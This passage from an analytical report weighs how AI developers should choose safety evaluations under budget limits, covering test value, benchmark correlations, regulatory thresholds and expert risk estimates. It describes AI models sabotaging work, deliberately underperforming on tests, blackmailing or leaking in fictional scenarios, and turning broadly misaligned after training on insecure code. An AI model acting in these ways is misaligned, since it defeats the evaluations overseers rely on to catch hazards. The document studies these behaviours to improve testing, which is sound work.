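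An evaluator could partly fix this by choosing the benchmarks that best predict the scores that matter. The choice depends on the aim. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the benchmarks that best preserved rankings, GPQA Diamond still came first, but a web-browsing test replaced Humanity's Last Exam in second place.

A stronger reply is that a prediction with an accurate margin of error helps the evaluator decide which tests to run. Suppose a model counts as a hacking hazard if it scores at least 50 on a certain test. As in the last section's example, a safeguard costs 2, an unprotected hazard costs 10 and the test costs 0.4. Assume the test would settle the question, the prediction's 90% range is 27 points wide, and prediction errors follow a normal distribution. All these numbers are illustrative except the width of the range, which is the average for BenchPress.

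| Predicted score | Chance of a hazard | Best choice without the test | Value of running the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | No safeguard | 0.06 |
| 40 | 11% | No safeguard | 0.89 |
| 50 | 50% | Safeguard | 1.00 |
| 60 | 89% | Safeguard | 0.22 |
| 70 | 99% | Safeguard | 0.01 |

The developer should run the test only if the predicted score is between about 37 and 57. The range extends further below 50 than above it because missing a hazard is worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard. Outside this range, the prediction is enough even though it might be wrong by ten points, but within it even a prediction with a typical error of 4.6 points cannot replace the test.

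The margin of error comes from past models, however, so it may be too narrow for a model that has suddenly gained a new ability. Predictions also depend on other people continuing to run tests and publish scores. Hugging Face argues that evaluators waste money by repeating one another's work, and that sharing detailed results would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks. A new evaluation has no past scores to learn from, and by the standard Zeng and Papailiopoulos set for their table, someone would have to run it on at least eight models before predicting its results.

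## The case for testing every serious threat

The value-of-information calculation covers only the threats someone has included, and BenchPress covers only tests with past scores. AI companies' safety policies and the European Union's rules start from the threats instead. With this approach, an evaluator lists the ways a system could cause grave harm and, for each one, sets a threshold of ability or behaviour at which the developer has to act. The evaluator then tests the system against every threshold.

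One reason to test every serious threat is that a test can look worthless only because the developer underestimates the hazard. In the earlier example with four tests, the sabotage test was worth 0.36 to a developer who put the chance of the hazard at 10%. A developer who put it at 5% would value the same test at nothing, because an alarm would raise the estimate to only 19%, just short of the 20% at which the safeguard is worth adding. This developer would release the model without the test or the safeguard and, if 5% was too low, would discover the error only after the harm occurred.

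A rule could require the developer to run the test and to apply the safeguard if the test raises an alarm. After the price of the test, this would leave the developer 0.22 worse off on average if the 5% estimate was right, and 0.92 better off if the chance was really 20%.

### Tests that developers already have to run

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them to find and reduce "systemic risks", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the European Commission's examples, which include losing control of a model and making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

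Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, a developer has to do the following before putting a model on the market:

1. List the systemic risks the model could pose, including several that the code names.
2. Evaluate the model for each risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.
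3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.
5. Decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as evaluations that miss an ability.

If the risks are unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards or restrict the release, then reassess the model. CSET said this minimum standard went far beyond industry practice at the time.

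The code is stricter about which threats to cover than about which tests to use. It gives examples of methods, from question sets to human-uplift studies, and lets the developer choose what suits the model and the risk. The estimates in step 3 can be as rough as "moderate", so a developer can comply without producing the numbers that a value-of-information calculation needs.

Developers' frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's act and for laws in California and New York, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets four thresholds.

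| Threat | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Systems with extensive access could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
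| Automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation |

Anthropic promises to analyse the risk from each of these threats in a report every three to six months. The list does not include hacking, the ability that led the company to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. A fixed list guarantees tests only for the threats on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has to argue separately that its list of ways a misaligned model could cause harm is sufficient.

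The policy also doesn't settle which tests to run. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its page of changes to the policy that ruling out that a model had passed the threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

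When rules require a minimum set of tests, that set takes the first share of the budget. In the notation used earlier, the evaluator now has to solve:

maximise V(S), subject to Σ price ≤ B and S containing a test for every threat on the list

If a rule required at least one test for each of the three hazards in the illustrative example, a developer with a budget of 1.0 could comply only by buying the cyber test, the sabotage test and the cheaper biology test, which was worth nothing. Together, the three are worth 1.24. Without the rule, the developer would buy the uplift trial and the cyber test, worth 1.846, and leave sabotage untested. The rule therefore reduces the value of testing by 0.606. With a budget of 1.2, the rule would not reduce the value, because the developer could afford the best test for each hazard.

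### What a test is worth beyond one release

Even a test that cannot affect the coming release may be worth running, because it can give early warning about the next model. If the danger threshold on some test is 50, a score of 45 might lead to the same release decision as a score of 20, but the 45 is a much better reason to start building a safeguard that will take six months. The EU code calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far, which would be hard to do without earlier scores.

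A record of evaluations across models takes years to build. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on its website, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. When METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1, it used trends across earlier models as background evidence. An evaluator who tested models only when the result might change a release would leave gaps in the data behind these trends.

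Thresholds also give outsiders something to check. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Without that threshold, METR could have disagreed with Anthropic only about the general level of risk.

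Outsiders can do little to hold a developer accountable if they can't discuss the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic can also change its thresholds. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and at least two of them clarified or revised a threshold, though it publishes a record of the changes.

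In principle, the value-of-information method can account for early warning and public evidence, because they matter only through the other decisions they improve, such as when to start on a safeguard or whether a government should step in. But the developer pays for the test, while much of the benefit goes to governments, other developers and the public. A developer that counts only its own gains will therefore run too few tests, which is an argument for making some of them compulsory. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) mentions one such benefit to others: test results can serve as common reference points in debates about regulation.

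### How gaps and small budgets delay detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when a set of tests has a gap. They arrange tests on a single scale of danger and estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. If y is the system's true level, y* is the threshold and r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u, then:

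chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level can reveal that the system has crossed the threshold. The system fails any test above its level, and passing a test below the threshold doesn't show that it has crossed. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the threshold is at level 5 and the tests have a sensitivity of 2 per level. The tests would have a 63% chance of detecting the crossing if the system were at 5.5, and an 86% chance if it were at 6. If the evaluator had no tests between 5 and 7, the chance would be zero until the system passed level 7, and would reach 63% only at 7.5.

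Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators building a set of tests to divide their money between tests for severe dangers and tests for abilities close to those of current systems. Their model is better suited to comparing degrees of one threat than to comparing different threats, such as hacking and biological threats, which do not belong on the same scale.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) later simulated what happens when an evaluator runs short of money. It used METR's data on the length of task a model can handle, which doubles roughly every seven months. Running a task costs roughly twice as much when the task would take a human twice as long. A full evaluation in the simulation covers the tasks over which a model's success rate falls from 90% to 10%. An evaluator with too little money drops the hardest tasks first.

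The hardest tasks are expensive, so an evaluator can save a lot by dropping a few of them. Suppose a full evaluation has tasks that take from one hour to 64 hours, with the same number of tasks for each doubling in length. By Bova's cost formula, an evaluator with half the money could keep 84% of the tasks, up to a length of about 32 hours. One with a quarter of the money could keep 68%, up to about 17 hours. Either evaluation would still look fairly complete, but it would lack the tasks closest to the danger.

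In Bova's simulation, the scoring method determined whether this delayed detection. Bova set the danger threshold at tasks that take a human about 12 days. (The paper prints the figure as "220 seconds" but describes it as roughly two weeks, so it must mean 2²⁰ seconds.) One method, which Bova considers close to usual practice, added up success rates and gave harder tasks more weight. Unless the budget was nearly full, this score reached the threshold late and was more likely never to reach it, because the evaluator had dropped the tasks that counted most.

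The other method, which METR uses, fits a curve to the model's success rates and finds the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This method showed no such delay, even with large budget cuts, because the curve made up for the missing tasks.

The simulation favours the fitted curve because Bova generated the results from a curve of the same kind. Real models may improve at long tasks in ways that their results on short ones do not predict. A curve can also only extend existing results, so it cannot help with a threat that nobody has tested.

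### Why a clean result is not proof of safety

Testing every threat on the list would still not show that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can only set a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might lack it, or the testers might not have found the prompt, tools or extra training that would bring it out. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one kind in a benchmark, but 71% on the first attempt after other researchers gave it a better scaffold.

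In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators who treat a clean result as reassuring assume that they have thought of every relevant threat, that a model able to do the dangerous task would also pass the test, and that they have brought out enough of the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, where evaluators only have to do better than the attackers. Evaluators could, for example, test a version of the model without safety training while keeping that version away from the public. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own and might deliberately do badly on tests. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to stop development if the defence is inadequate.

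Early warning depends on assumptions too. Evaluators usually look for a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. But both might appear in the same model, or the dangerous one might appear before the next round of tests.

A clean result is still some evidence of safety, as long as a dangerous model is less likely to produce one than a harmless model. But it is hard to know how much less likely. The illustrative uplift trial was worth 0.966 assuming it detects 99% of dangerous models. If it detected only 90%, a developer who dropped the safeguard after every clean result would lose 1.68 on average. Dropping the safeguard after a clean result makes sense only if the trial detects at least about 96% of dangerous models.

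For some threats, the evaluator also needs to know how a model does on its worst attempts, because a safeguard has to work every time, while an attacker may need a model to break into a system only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently on repeated tries and across the variants.

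Kelly and colleagues tested everyday tasks and built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often a safeguard would fail. But the figures are another reason to pay for repeated runs, which make testing every threat more expensive.

Choosing each run based on earlier results can reduce the number of repeats needed. In the airline tests by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 24 of the 70 tasks did not fail in any recorded trial. Spreading 50 trials evenly across the tasks used about 17 of them (34.2%) on those 24 tasks, while this adaptive method used one or two (2.8%).

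However, "never failed" is limited evidence of safety, because each task had only 6 to 17 recorded trials. At the usual 95% confidence level, a task with no failures in six trials could still fail as much as 39% of the time, and one with no failures in 17 trials could fail as much as 16% of the time. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that their method does not replace full coverage, and that a task with few trials is unexamined rather than safe. Fifty trials are also too few to cover all 70 tasks. With 100 trials, an evaluator could run every task once and let the adaptive method choose tasks for the other 30.

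### The risk of testing everything too thinly

If a fixed budget has to cover every threat, each test may be too weak to change a decision, like the cheaper biology test. Anthropic's early policy required evaluations every three months, but in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do). It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

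Outside evaluators can have even less time. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. METR ran a few tests and relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It called its assessment preliminary.

Defenders of full coverage can reply that every threat needs some attention but not the same amount. The EU code already works partly this way. Developers run lighter tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training, and look more closely if the results call for it. Before release, they do not have to repeat assessments that still apply. Spreading the work out also leaves less for the last week before release.

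A developer can also protect against a threat without first proving that the model poses it, as Anthropic did with its biology filters on Claude Mythos Preview. In the illustrative example, a developer with a budget of 1.0 could keep the biology safeguard and buy only the cyber and sabotage tests. That set is worth 1.24, the same as with the cheaper biology test added. The EU code would still require some evaluation of the biology risk, but the developer could spend the remaining 0.4 on checking that the safeguard works, which the example has so far assumed.

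## Do evaluation results inform one another as nearby wells do?

An evaluator who cannot run a strong test for every threat could still learn about many of them if each result was also evidence about untested threats. Geologists make this kind of inference when they use a well, which samples only the rock it passes through, to revise their estimates for the surrounding ground. The value of a drilling campaign depends on how far from the wells those revisions extend.

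### What distance does for a geologist

Rock tends to change gradually, so the correlation between two places falls as the distance between them grows. Eidsvik and colleagues use a simple rule for this, the exponential covariance:

C(h) = σ² · exp(−ηh)

C(h) is the covariance between values at two places a distance h apart, σ² is the variance at any one place, and η sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Dividing C(h) by σ² gives the correlation, exp(−ηh). Eidsvik and colleagues define the correlation range, R, as 3/η, the distance at which the correlation has fallen to 0.05. If R is 300 metres, the correlation is 0.61 at 50 metres, 0.37 at 100 metres and 0.14 at 200 metres.

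Putting this rule into the earlier formulas for estimating the rock at a place with no well gives:

expected value = average + exp(−3h/R) × (measured value − average)

remaining variance = σ² × (1 − exp(−6h/R))

The geologist therefore needs only an average, a variance and a range to get the covariance between any two places on the map, including places where nobody has drilled. Without such a rule, they would have to estimate 1,326 correlations for 52 sites, one for each pair. Geologists can even use data from another field to estimate how strongly nearby places are related. In *The Value of Information in Spatial Decision Making* (2006), Bhattacharjya, Eidsvik and Mukerji used seismic data from the Glitne field in the North Sea to estimate how alike neighbouring patches of rock are, then applied that number to a field they assumed to be similar.

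### Thirty boreholes and 52 tunnel sites

The mine studied by Eidsvik and colleagues shows how much the range matters. Rock could fall at 52 places in its tunnels, and the risk grows with the number of cracks in the rock. Bolting a site costs 30 units. Leaving it unbolted costs an average of 1 unit per crack, and the expected number of cracks is 35, with a standard deviation of 10. So without more information, the company should bolt every site. But it can drill up to 30 boreholes to look for places where the rock is sound enough to leave unbolted.

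Suppose one reading finds only 20 cracks. The company should then leave unbolted any site where this reading lowers the estimate from the formula above to less than 30. That covers sites up to about 110 metres away if the range is 300 metres, but only up to about 46 metres away if the range is 125 metres.

The table compares drilling only the best single borehole with continuing after it by each of the three shortcuts described earlier for drilling campaigns. The values include the cost of any later boreholes but not the 1.5 cost of the first.

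| Correlation range | First borehole only | Fixed order, by standalone value | Fixed order, allowing for overlap | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 m | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 225 m | 3.6 | 5.9 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| 300 m | 5.1 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 25.3 |
| 30 km | 81 | 88 | 93 | 94 |

Choosing one step ahead makes the campaign worth almost five times as much as the first borehole alone at 225 and 300 metres, but only about a sixth more at 125 metres and at 30 kilometres.

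When the range is very short, a borehole reveals little about most tunnel sites or about what the other boreholes would find, so the company has little reason to change its plans after seeing the result. At 125 metres, the first borehole is not worth its price. When the range is very long, the first borehole provides most of the value that drilling could add. Eidsvik and colleagues' figures imply that knowing the exact number of cracks at all 52 sites would be worth about 103, whatever the range. At 30 kilometres, the first borehole provides 81 of that, leaving at most 22 for all the others. Between these extremes, a result changes the odds elsewhere enough to affect where the company should drill next, but leaves enough doubt for the next borehole to be useful.

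The two fixed orders differ so much because the boreholes overlap. Borehole 4 has the fourth-highest value by itself, but it covers much the same ground as boreholes 1 and 2. A company that ranks boreholes by standalone value would still drill it fourth, unless it had already stopped drilling.

### Correlation without a map

The value-of-information formula does not include distance. Bhattacharjya and colleagues apply it to a whole field by treating the conditions at all the sites as a single state. The formula then needs a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of conditions. These conditions could equally be a model's abilities and tendencies. In the earlier carbon-storage example, the two sites shared a geological cause, and the calculation did not use the distance between them.

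Correlation can make an otherwise worthless test valuable. Bhattacharjya and colleagues describe a manager choosing nature reserves from nine plots of land. Each plot costs 1, has a 50% chance of containing an endangered species, and earns 5 if it does. A survey is right 70% of the time on each plot. If the plots are unrelated, a plot reported as "absent" still has a 30% chance of containing the species and is still worth choosing, so the survey is worth nothing. If all nine plots were certain to be alike, six or more reports of "absent" would justify rejecting them all, and the survey would be worth about 2.8.

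However, the survey's value can fall as correlation rises if the manager can afford only some of the plots. The survey is then useful mainly for telling good plots from bad ones, which matters less when neighbouring plots are alike. Similarly, strongly correlated hazards would make a test more useful to a developer deciding whether to restrict a model altogether, but perhaps less useful to one deciding which two of five safeguards to build.

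AI evaluators have difficulty filling in the joint distribution. Three hazards that are each present or absent have eight possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Even a simplified version based on pairs needs 190 correlations for 20 hazards. Evaluators can estimate the correlation between two tests that they have already run on many models. For a new kind of test they have no such record, and they cannot estimate the correlation from distance on a map, as appraisers of wells can.

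Something like distance does exist within a single kind of test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a method from human exam design that puts models and questions on the same scale:

chance of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's position, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates models above b from those below it. A question is most informative when b is close to θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's score on several safety benchmarks with about ten questions by choosing each one based on the answers so far, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

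A geologist knows where a site is before drilling, but researchers had to run the questions on many models to find out how difficult they were. The closest equivalent to a site's location in AI testing may be METR's measure of task length, since evaluators can time human experts on a task before any model attempts it. Evaluators can use that measure to compare software tasks, but not to work out how much a hacking result should change their estimate of a biological threat.

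### How safety results correlate so far

Capability test results are clearly related. In BenchPress, the program for predicting missing scores, all 133 benchmarks contribute to the general-ability factor in the same direction. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked this using only published scores, 131 of the 133 rose with the factor. An evaluator can therefore expect a model that does well on most capability tests to do fairly well on a new one, and this probably applies to many dangerous abilities too.

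The benchmark labelled "Safety" has one of the five weakest links to that factor. This is only a hint that safety is different, because the other four include tests of document reading and very hard mathematics, and because "Safety" is a single column in a table made up mostly of capability tests.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. More capable models did better on tests of moral knowledge and of common misconceptions, but were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer and behaved worse in text-based adventure games. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of knowledge tend to track capability while tests of propensity may not, but warned against relying on this distinction without measuring whether it holds.

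Two studies offer mixed evidence on that suggestion. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) put 24 models through 904 conversations designed to tempt them into misbehaving. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on knowledge tests with how often they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and with how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models behaved more safely.

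| Study | Safety measure | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Moral knowledge | 26 | +0.82 |
| Ren and colleagues | Avoiding common misconceptions | 26 | +0.81 |
| Ren and colleagues | Good conduct in adventure games | 26 | −0.50 |
| Ren and colleagues | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | 26 | −0.67 |
| Petrova and Burden | General alignment score | 19 | +0.72 |
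| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 21 | −0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, with more models | 40 | −0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues | Resisting jailbreaks | 41 | +0.34 |

With results this mixed, an evaluator cannot assume even the direction of the link for a new propensity test.

Safety tests might still be related to one another. Petrova and Burden scored 37 kinds of behaviour and found that 95.3% of the correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.54. A single factor explained 60.2% of the variation. Only self-preservation had a negative link to that factor, and at −0.11 the two were close to unrelated. Petrova and Burden suggest that evaluators might be able to test a few behaviours and use them as proxies for the rest.

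This finding calls for caution because the study had fewer models than behaviours, and the same language model graded every conversation, which could have made the scores look more alike. Petrova and Burden also point out that developers may train against many kinds of misbehaviour at once. In that case, good results on honesty would predict good results on manipulation only as long as developers kept working on both.

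Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks and needed three factors to describe their safety: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on the context. Together the three factors explained 77% of the variation, whereas a single factor explained only 47%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so a developer who made a model stricter could improve one safety score and worsen another.

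The benchmarks' subjects were a poor guide to which scores grouped together. Five of the eight test whether models refuse harmful requests, but only three of those five formed a group. Of the other two, Do-Not-Answer grouped with a test of truthfulness and AdvBench with a health benchmark. AdvBench and the health benchmark are also the only two that software grades by looking for set phrases, so their scores may be related partly because of how they are graded.

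Tests of AI agents seem to agree even less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found no evidence that such benchmarks rank models alike. Agreement between the benchmarks was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Wang and colleagues compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models, and these rankings also differed. Llama-3.1-8B scored best at not completing harmful tasks, but when judging records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless. Its good score may partly reflect limited ability, since the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

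Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Related tests can agree, though. After allowing for models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark of harmful agent tasks and the separate jailbreak test, both of which measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Of these results, this one is the most like two neighbouring wells, but it also means that the second test adds little new information.

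### From many models to one model

The correlation between two safety tests across models can greatly overstate how much one result helps predict the other for a particular model. An evaluator usually knows how capable the model is and who made it before running either test, so the first result helps predict the second only if it adds something to that knowledge.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that two tests have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and 0.8 with general ability. The correlation that remains among equally capable models is:

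(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.17

The first test would narrow an evaluator's uncertainty about the second by 29% if the evaluator knew nothing about the model, but by only about 1% if they already knew its general ability.

Part of any correlation between capability and safety across the whole market may reflect who made each model. When Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, the correlation varied in direction and averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar.

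Training experiments provide better evidence about a single model, because researchers can change one behaviour and see what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

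A bad result in one area can therefore be a warning about others, depending on why the model behaves that way. A clean result is less informative, because the experiment showed that one fault can spread, not that a model without that fault is free of others.

### A link between hacking and sabotage

The example with four tests assumed that the hazards were independent. This example assumes that hacking ability and a tendency to sabotage are related, and that the two tests make independent errors. The other illustrative numbers are unchanged. Of the possible systems, 30% have the hacking ability and 10% tend to sabotage. Each safeguard costs 2, prevents a loss of 10, and is worth adding when the chance of its hazard is above 20%.

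In the most extreme case, only systems with the hacking ability tend to sabotage. Of 1,000 possible systems, the cyber test would flag 410, and 90 of those (22%) would tend to sabotage, just enough to justify the sabotage safeguard as well. Adding it to all 410 would cost 820 and prevent losses of 900, a gain of 80. This raises the cyber test's value from 0.88 to 0.96 per system.

Suppose instead that the chance of sabotage is 25% in systems that can hack and 3.6% in the rest, which is still about a sevenfold difference. After a cyber alarm, the chance of sabotage is only 18%, so the developer would not add the sabotage safeguard, and the cyber test is still worth 0.88.

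With these numbers, the link raises the value of the cyber test only if sabotage occurs in more than about 29.5% of systems with the hacking ability. This threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between the hazards, and the highest possible correlation here is 0.51.

As in the mine, the developer can gain more by testing in sequence. The cyber test costs 0.4 and the sabotage test 0.2. The table shows the value of two plans after subtracting these costs.

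| Chance of sabotage with / without hacking ability | Both tests at once | Cyber test, then sabotage test only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% (no link) | 0.640 | 0.546 |
| 25% / 3.6% | 0.667 | 0.785 |
| 33% / 0% | 0.800 | 0.918 |

In both cases with a link, the developer should skip the sabotage test after a clean cyber result. In the middle row, a clean result would leave the chance of sabotage below 5%, and even an alarm from the sabotage test would raise it only to 18%. The link can therefore save the developer money on the sabotage test, even though it added nothing to the value of the cyber test by itself.

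However, if the hazards were independent, assuming a link and skipping the sabotage test after a clean cyber result would reduce the value from 0.640 to 0.546.

### The data needed to decide

Existing studies are too small to show whether such links are strong enough to matter. With about 20 models, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more after controlling for general knowledge, well above the 0.43 that matters in the example. By the usual formula for continuous scores, estimating a correlation near 0.4 to within 0.1 requires about 270 unrelated models. Even Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had only 192, many of them from the same developers.

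The most useful data would come from testing a large, shared set of models for both dangerous abilities and dangerous propensities under the same conditions. Researchers could then calculate how much one result helps to predict another after allowing for a model's general ability, developer and release date. The set would need to include models that have these hazards. If only one model in ten tends to sabotage, a set of 200 would contain about 20 such models.

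To replace distance, researchers would need a measure of how similar two tests are that they can calculate before running either one. They might count the skills or attack steps the tests share. They could then check whether results become less correlated as tests become less similar, which is how geologists fit a correlation range. Subject labels do not look promising, since they made no clear difference to BenchPress's predictions. A fair trial would be to predict the results of an entirely new kind of test and then run it.

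Researchers could address the question for a single model by training some copies of it to be better at hacking and seeing whether those copies became more likely to sabotage their users' work. This would separate the effect of hacking ability from differences between developers, but the result might not hold for abilities that arise in ordinary training.

Until such data exist, evaluators can repeat the calculation with different assumed strengths for the link and see which choices change. In all three cases in the example, the developer should run the cyber test, and should also run the sabotage test if the cyber test raises an alarm. The strength of the link affects only whether to run the sabotage test after a clean cyber result.

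## Can the probabilities and losses be supplied?

To value an evaluation, a developer needs a set of possible systems, the probability of each one, and the loss each release plan would cause if that system were the real one. An oil company can get most of the equivalent numbers from physics, similar oil fields and the price of oil. AI evaluators have past AI models and a few early risk models, but they depend heavily on expert judgement, and experts can disagree by a factor of ten or more.

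### Where oil companies get their numbers

Engineers can simulate each possible reservoir using the physics of fluids in rock, then convert the result into money. In their test of production measurements, Barros and colleagues priced oil at $80 a barrel, charged $5 for each barrel of water injected or produced, and discounted future income by 15% a year. Oil has a market price, though it may turn out to be very different from the one they assumed.

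The geology is less certain than the simulations make it look. Caineta (2010), in *Applying Spatial Bootstrap and Bayesian Update in uncertainty assessment*, points out that companies usually treat their geological concept of a field as certain, although it is based on only a few wells. Using data from a Middle East reservoir, Caineta simulated three versions of the rock that differed in the distance over which porosity stayed correlated. He drilled imaginary wells in each version, estimated the porosity under each of the three assumptions about that distance, and found that which assumption worked best depended on the prior.

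Oil production forecasts can be poor too. A 2020 paper from the Bratvold Lab is titled "Production Forecasting: Optimistic and Overconfident—Over and Over Again". But oil companies eventually see what a field produces, so they can find out how wrong their forecasts were. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes this way, because the catastrophes have not happened.

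### Expert estimates of AI misuse

Benchmarks can show that a model has an ability, but not how often people would misuse it or how much damage they would do. Records of past attacks seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Analysts therefore ask experts to estimate the frequency and the damage, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for power plants, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

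Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. In each one:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts about ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and nine took part. The experts imagined an AI system that could solve a given hacking task, gave a range for each of the four factors, discussed their answers and revised them. Murray and colleagues then drew values at random from these ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of losses. Multiplying the estimates can compound their errors. If all four were half the true value, the total would be a sixteenth of the true value.

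The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues used a language model to play the roles of five different experts. On the ransomware attacks, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The model's and the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total losses could differ more than tenfold.

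The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves, possibly only because they were too alike. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a survey question, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

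Biological misuse is harder to estimate because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes, experts don't have decades of incident data as they do for cyberattacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual deaths from epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, assuming AI systems give these people substantial help and nobody adds safeguards. The expected number is 14,000, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers gave a median estimate of 8,000 and a similarly wide range.

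Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to estimate the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

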